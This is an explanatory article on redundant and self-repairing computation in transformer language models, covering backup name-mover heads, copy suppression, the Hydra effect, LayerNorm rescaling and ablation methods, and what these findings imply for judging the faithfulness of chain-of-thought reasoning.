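# Redundant and self-repairing computation in language models, and what it means for judging their written reasoning

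## What does it mean for a model to reach one answer by several routes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, uses those scores to select the next token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process. Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as an account of how the model got there. But researchers who study the inside of these networks keep finding several pathways to the same answer, and when they disable one part, another sometimes takes over its function. This is usually called redundancy, and it makes the written reasoning harder to interpret, because such an account seems to assume that the model reached its answer in only one way.

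### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and both words refer to matrix arithmetic.

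The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head carries information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, mixes the vectors at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in one layer run in parallel. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It amounts to a large bank of pattern detectors, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the stream, more strongly the better the stream matches its pattern.

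After the last layer the model multiplies the final stream by a matrix $W_U$, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in a form that simplifies to

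$$\text{logits} = xW_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} h\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\,W_U,$$

where $x$ is the vector of the last token in the prompt, and $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and MLP layers at that position. Every component has its own entry in the score for "Rome". There is one wrinkle. Just before the multiplication the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that the contributions add up only as long as one holds this factor fixed.

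Parallel routes come with this design. Take a toy transformer with two layers, one head in each, no MLP layers and fixed attention weights. If $W^1$ and $W^2$ stand for what the two heads do to a vector, the whole computation expands into four terms:

$$xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U.$$

One path skips both heads, two go through a single head, and the last goes through both in turn. Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of paths, so ten layers give 1,024. The architecture makes these paths available, but training determines what each one does and how many matter for a given answer. The paths are also not independent, because the second head reads a stream that already contains the first head's output. The second head's output can therefore build on the first head's output or change when that output is missing.

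### Taking parts out

Researchers' standard way to find out what a component does is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, and seeing what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the last option in most situations. To find where a model handles the identity of a landmark, they would run the model on "The Louvre is in", save its internal values, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component overwritten by its saved value, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The two prompts share a language, a sentence form and a question about location, so any change comes from the landmark. Zeroing the component would disturb everything else it carries as well.

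This technique, activation patching, works in two directions. Copying a value from the altered prompt into the original run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying a value from the original prompt into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, noising them one at a time breaks nothing, so only denoising reveals them. If the answer needs both, only noising reveals them, because restoring one without the other doesn't bring the answer back.

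This example uses invented numbers to show what ablation measures. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and we measure the logit difference, which is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Attention head A is in an earlier layer than attention head B.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
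| A zeroed, B held as it was | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A zeroed, B free to react | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| B zeroed | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing head A while head B is held fixed lowers the score by 3.0. This is head A's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score by itself. When head B is allowed to change, the score falls by only 1.0, which is head A's total effect. The total effect is smaller because head B makes up for most of the damage. Researchers call such a change self-repair, and they call a component like head B a backup head. One would naively expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component also deprives later components of their input. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would record losses of 1.0 and 0.5 and conclude that neither matters much, though the model loses 3.5 of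 its 4.0 points when both are removed.

Researchers use measurements like these to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that researchers rarely claim that the set is the smallest possible; the usual test shows only that it is sufficient. If a model has two complete parallel paths, either one alone would pass that test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add that a search that rewards small circuits favours dropping the other path, so a published circuit can be sufficient and still omit half of what the model was doing.

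### Written reasoning and the process it should match

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each token is added to the model's input, where attention heads at later positions can use it, so the text may be part of the computation as well as a description of it. The layers also do a lot of latent computation, which never appears as text, at every position. The architecture doesn't force this computation to agree with the written reasoning.

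Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model in fact reached its output. The definition owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who separated faithfulness from plausibility, the power of an explanation to convince people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. (Researchers on circuits use the word more narrowly, for a circuit that reproduces the model's output when it runs alone.)

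Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They were writing about explanations such as heat maps over the input words, but their definition also applies to chains of thought. Its weakness in both cases is that it doesn't establish what a reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg raised these questions themselves and, finding no agreed answer in the literature, identified the assumptions behind the tests then in use. One, which they call the Model Assumption, holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical behaviour must be unfaithful. But one model could have memorised a table of sums that another calculates, and faithful explanations of the two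 would differ.

Another common test erases the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. The test relies on the Linearity Assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The test can fail when either of two words is enough for the decision, because erasing only one would leave the decision unchanged even if the model had used that word.

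Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them. They regard strict faithfulness as practically unattainable, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They want a graded notion, so that researchers can call a method faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs. This is sensible, but it still assumes there is a single process to compare the explanation with.

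A network's full run of arithmetic from prompt to logits is a single process. But a few sentences of English cannot report billions of multiplications, so whoever writes or judges those sentences has to decide what they may leave out. That decision is mostly about the level of detail when there is one pathway, but when there are several, it is also about which of them to mention.

### Four arrangements that share a name

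"Redundancy" covers at least four situations, and a good explanation has to do something different in each. In the table, two pathways, P and Q, together produce a score of 4 for the right answer. The numbers are again invented.

| Arrangement | Example | Score without P | Score without Q | Score without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions that add up | Two heads each raise the score for "Rome" by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
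| Complementary pathways | To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a neuron needs both words, and a head has to fetch the word "Nobel" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overdetermination | Two neurons are active together, and each alone drives a third to its ceiling | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Preemption | One head does the work while a backup head stays nearly silent | 3 (4 with a perfect backup) | 4 | 0 |

Real cases do not always fit one row. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raise the scores of many things connected with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads respond to the word "country" and raise the scores of country names, including "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets both increases and so scores highest. The contributions are additive because each mechanism independently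 raises the score of the right answer, and they are also complementary because most of the mechanisms could not have picked out that answer alone. Some heads also raise the score of a fact that doesn't answer the prompt, such as "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence that different arrangements coexist in one model. They treated the arrangements as logic gates (AND for complementary inputs, OR for interchangeable ones, ADDER for sums) and sorted the connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by whether noising, denoising or both could detect them. The model's task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one at AND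 gates, but much more at ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection did little, but the sorting method almost guaranteed that result. The gates' inputs are stronger evidence, because OR gates drew almost all of theirs from components with the same function, while AND gates combined components with different functions.

Their OR class lumps overdetermination together with preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) separates the two with a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike at once, both break the bottle, though either would have been enough. If Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The bottle still breaks in both cases if one throw is removed, so telling them apart requires looking at what happens when neither is removed. For a network,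 this means checking whether the second pathway was active before the first was ablated. Mueller counts backup heads as preemption and notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. On this view, joint causes in networks mostly have additive effects.

Whether two components add to each other's effect or overdetermine it depends on how the effect is measured. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and nothing else affects it. Removing one head cuts the difference from 6 to 3, so their effects on the logits are additive. But the model still outputs "Rome", as it would with either head alone, so together they overdetermine the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because all-or-nothing measures hide contributions of this kind, but a reader of a chain of thought usually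 cares about the answer.

Suppose a model writes that the Colosseum is in Rome, that Rome is in Italy, and that the answer is therefore Italy. If the step through Rome is one of several contributions that add up to the answer's score, the text is partly faithful, and we can ask how much of the score that step accounts for. If the step works only in combination with another, the text omits a necessary part of the computation. Under overdetermination, where each of two pathways is sufficient, the text names a real cause but omits an equally important one. Blocking the step through Rome would then leave the answer unchanged, which may wrongly suggest that the text is unfaithful. Under preemption, where one pathway produces the answer and another is a backup, the text's faithfulness depends on which of the two the step through Rome was. If it was the backup, the text describes a computation that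 the model could have relied on but didn't. These cases raise the question of which pathways the written reasoning must describe when several produce an answer.

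## What takes over when the attention heads that write an answer are removed?

The first known example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, on the task that Chen and colleagues later used for their logic gates. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

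### From two names to one

The task can be solved by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to one chosen destination while holding the other heads fixed. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

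The computation starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which usually continue repeated patterns, add much the same signal through a different mechanism. At the last word of the prompt, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to the position where the model has to answer. There the signal shifts the name-mover heads' attention from "John" to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output.

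The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by position in the layer, counting from zero. On average, they give 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

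### Eight heads that appear after a knockout

Most of the roles in this circuit have several heads each, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found, all at once, by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most. They kept the eight with the largest effects and named them backup name movers.

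Of the eight heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold for including heads was arbitrary, though the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's performance. The arbitrary threshold matters because later researchers have treated the list as the correct answer.

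With the backups included, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference when it runs alone. Because that test can miss a parallel route, Wang and colleagues added a stricter one, which they call completeness. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares the average logit difference $F$ that remains in each:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

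If the circuit lacks a parallel route that the model has, removing some set of heads from both will break the circuit but leave the model working. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads in one role, produced only small gaps between the circuit's score and the model's, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's score. These sets mixed heads from several roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. The standard example of a circuit with backups is therefore incomplete, and nobody knew what it was missing.

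Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that models develop backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favours models that can work without any one part.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Path patching also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads help the model hedge, so that it incurs a lower loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what head 10.7 does across ordinary web text, and this behavior explains part of the repair.

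Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", a model's earlier layers favour "love" as the next word, because they tend to predict words that have already occurred. This prediction, carried in the residual stream, causes head 10.7 to attend back to the earlier "love". The head then lowers the score of the word it attends to, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

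In the sentence about Mary and John, the negative heads suppress the name movers' prediction, but too weakly to change the answer. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress. As an invented example, suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Without the name movers, the negative head has nothing to suppress, so the total is 0. The name movers had a direct effect of 3, but removing them lowers the logit difference by only 2. This counts as self-repair under the usual definition, even though no other head has started to supply the answer.

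McDougall and colleagues confirmed the dependence by giving the negative heads the name movers' output from a three-name sentence, which almost eliminated the negative heads' preference for attending to "Mary" over "John". To find out how much of the repair works this way, they ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct effect on the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise, and that share of the self-repair on this task is not evidence that the model has a second way to reach "Mary".

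When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. The name movers' output therefore normally keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", and when that output is removed, they attend to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not establish which part of the output has this effect. They tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", by deleting it from what the later heads received. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, and the direction explained only part of the negative heads' response.

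The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a prediction, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Copy suppression can therefore hide the importance of heads that suppress an answer as well as heads that support it.

McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so this source of self-repair doesn't require dropout. It is still unknown whether dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

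### Comparing each head with the name movers present and removed

The knockout that exposed the backups was a check on one circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, made it into a general method. The researcher names a set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head $u$ by how much its ablation effect grows when the primary heads are gone:

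$$\text{score}(u) = E_{\text{removed}}(u) - E_{\text{present}}(u).$$

$E$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output. If $v_i$ is the resulting change in the logit of token $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then $E$ is the average over prompts of

$$\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting most. Subtracting the average removes any change that all the logits share, since such a change leaves the probabilities as they were. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. A head that is equally important in both conditions gets a score of zero, as does an irrelevant one, while a backup gets a positive score.

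Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. They construct a model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the contribution that produces the answer, and $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are in place and 0 when they are removed. The backup head's activation, $b$, is normally 1, and ablating the head sets it to 0. Another head also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

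When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 for any $b$, so ablating the backup has no effect. Slightly changing its activation also has no effect, and gradient methods estimate the effect of such small changes. The irrelevant head gives the same readings, so any score based on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect must rank the two equally. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

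GPT-2 small comes fairly close to this on the two-name task. Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.57 in the intact model, then removed the heads in groups.

| Heads removed | Sum of the heads' separate effects | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The loss of 0.28 is about 11% of the score. Wang and colleagues reported 5%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero instead of an average and used a single sentence template. In the last row, removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas random sets of the same size show almost no excess. The model still keeps 1.27 of its 2.57 points without the eleven heads, so other components must also support the right name.

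In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference. When they are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those 133 heads include the negative ones, so this fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that much of the recovery comes from heads that stop opposing the answer. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps, the backups' response grew at each step.

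### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the 141 heads that are not name movers, treating the eight documented backups as the correct answers. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method they ran on the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665.

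Most of the gain comes from comparing each head's ablation effect before and after the removal. Ranking heads by the later effect alone gave an AUC of only 0.758, because it also picks up heads that were already important. When Gong and colleagues applied the before-and-after comparison to the gradient-based method, its AUC reached 0.938. The ranking is less accurate at the top than the AUC suggests, since only four of the eight backup heads were among the eight highest-ranked heads.

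The answer key also favours this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking for the heads that then mattered, much like the new score does. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second key using only the intact model. It consists of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names, but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on this key, and ranking by single ablations reached 0.444. The high score is reassuring, but the low score is less informative because a method that looks for large effects will almost inevitably miss heads chosen for their small contributions.

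The backups can also be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns a perfectly dormant backup and a short list of measurements on single heads, because the real backups are already slightly active. But the first ranking requires already knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing how a name mover behaves.

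Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. With these sets as the primary heads, the AUC on new prompts averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, and a disturbance of similar size elsewhere does not reproduce it.

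The method therefore depends heavily on which primary heads the researcher chooses. Leaving some out does little harm, since a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. If nobody has mapped the main circuit for a behaviour, the researcher has no known primary heads to start from.

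### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

A head can become more important after a removal without being responsible for the recovery. To test which heads contribute to it, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from responding to the ablation. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads, so the selected heads contribute to the repair. But freezing the heads whose activity most resembled that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so a large drop in this test doesn't show that the frozen heads are specifically backups.

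They then returned to the completeness problem by measuring the incompleteness of a circuit without the backups, defined as the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's response. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads cut the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads raised it slightly to 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30, which suggests that the original list left out heads that take part in the repair. However, ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. That ranking is much worse at finding the documented backups, so a circuit can match the model's overall response without containing the same parts.

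For this reason Gong and colleagues also removed the selected heads along with the name movers, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. The gap for random heads was 1.24, so on this measure the match is only moderately better than chance, though the researchers describe it as close. The full output distributions agreed more clearly, with a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

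Evidence beyond the documented backups is weaker. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets with three prompt forms each, and compared every head's score with how much repair it accounted for in a freezing test. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They then tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on a different task, which was to continue a random sequence of tokens that the prompt had already shown once. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads in each model. Removing these together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing them with ten random heads. But a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well on average, and ranking heads by single ablations did better in three of the eight models and nearly tied in a fourth.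 None of these models has a documented list of backup heads. The results show that the chosen heads matter to the task when the main induction heads are missing, but many of them may have been contributing all along.

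## How widespread is self-repair, and what produces it?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could be peculiar to that early, small model or to the narrow task of finishing a sentence about two names. They could also result from dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Researchers have since looked at other models and at ordinary text, and have found self-repair in nearly every model they tested, though much of what they measured is not a second way of reaching the answer.

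### Factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top token. They averaged the total effect over 15 ablations, each of which replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

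For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer and recalculated the direct effect of every later one. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off.

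Some late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model these layers lower the score of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it by less. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure, and they use a toy model to show how easily it can be mistaken for the Hydra effect in an ablation. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score. With complete erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the early one added, so the output is always 0. With a perfect replacement, a later component adds 1 only when the early one is missing, so the output is always 1. Removing the early component therefore leaves the output unchanged in both networks, even though its contribution reached the output only in the network with a replacement.

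In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the repair after early ablations, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The repair was also most predictable at layer 23, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

The model's training used no dropout, so neither response requires it. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout explanation, which is a little too strong, because dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2 small. Training also seems to have protected the model against damage that never occurs in use, which is puzzling. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks components during training, which would favour networks that can tolerate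 such damage.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and smaller ablations might give tidier results. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

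Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the head was helping and the result is negative, later components contributed less to the correct token's logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

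Rushing and Nanda looked mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average, so removing a head still did some harm, but it varied widely between tokens. The model might make up for almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case it did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

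Further training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied the same measure to one name mover, head 9.9, during fine-tuning on the two-name task, and found that the head's self-repair grew as training continued.

### Rescaling the final stream

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of the Pythia models. Attention heads and MLP layers in these models run side by side, so the only operation after a last-layer head is the final rescaling, called LayerNorm. It divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the model's prediction tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which makes every remaining contribution larger. When nothing else can react, the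 logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

In an invented example, a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. The introduction to their paper instead gives 30% as a possible share of the self-repair. The estimate depends on keeping only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, because the raw averages were too extreme to interpret. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

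Later estimates of rescaling's contribution are lower. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the two-name task in six Pythia models, and their figures imply that rescaling offset between 1% and 15% of the direct effect they removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. The choice of measure may explain part of the drop. Rescaling adds an amount proportional to the quantity measured, and both later studies measured the difference between the logits of competing answers, which can be much smaller than a single token's logit.

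This kind of repair, however large, multiplies every component's contribution by the same positive number. Apart from the effect of a small fixed term in some models, this can change the leading token's margin but not which token leads, so the repair is not another way of computing the answer.

### Neurons that subtract what a head has added

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons in the MLP layers. Like copy-suppression heads, these neurons subtract less when the head they respond to is removed.

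In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and identified the neuron that repaired the most damage on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less after the ablation. A few such neurons can have a large effect. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

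The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Selecting the most helpful neurons after the fact exaggerates their share of the repair. Many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

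Researchers can also observe erasure without removing any part of the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven open model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The next layer cancelled nearly everything the previous layer had just added along some directions, but added more of the same along others.

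Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. When they doubled it, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often produced output in the missing direction, especially early in the network. This looks like repair, but they warn that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally enters, and that a different mechanism may be responsible.

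GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, which would mean that dropout inhibits one form of correction instead of causing it. GPT-2 still repairs itself, so this opposition can't be the whole explanation for self-repair.

### Later layers that finish the work

Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The earliest one that receives the cue does it, and its output keeps later heads from repeating it. If that head is removed, the cue stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Self-repair would then arise as a by-product of training, even if no heads were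 ablated during training.

Some of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names. The backups also copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than fill in for the name movers. In GPT-2 medium, they tripled the output of head 21.1 and added it to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and larger additions lowered it further. This would be expected if the head's output signals that its task is already done.

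However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda also report, anecdotally, that neither induction heads nor heads that attend to the previous token seem to be repaired. Some computations, such as the one that includes the S-inhibition heads, need several specialised steps in order, and later layers may be unable to repeat those steps. The hypothesis may therefore describe only some tasks.

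Gupta and colleagues looked for the same kind of correction by converting the residual stream after each Pythia layer into logits. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong one peaked before the final layer and then fell, which looks like later layers correcting an excess. In the two largest, the lead rose until the final layer. But when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, its average lead peaked at the final layer in every model. The excess therefore depends on which tokens the right name is compared with, so it is weak evidence of a general correction process.

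Where iterative inference does apply, it is a case of preemption, with the later head as the backup.

### Could ablation itself produce the repair?

Ablating a component may put a network in a state that no prompt could produce. The network was not trained on such states, so Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair could be an uninteresting side effect. How far an ablation moves the network from its normal states depends on the value that replaces the component's output.

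| Ablation | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | May be far from anything the component normally outputs |
| Mean | The average output over many prompts | The average may match no real output |
| Resample | The output on another prompt | Results vary with the prompt, so researchers must average many |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation leave in place whatever stays constant between prompts, such as general grammatical processing. Zero ablation removes that too. It was also harsher in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where a working circuit needed more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. But in the image classifiers tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018),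 zeroing did much less damage than inserting the mean. Resampling at least uses a value that the component really produces, but puts it in a context where it wouldn't normally occur.

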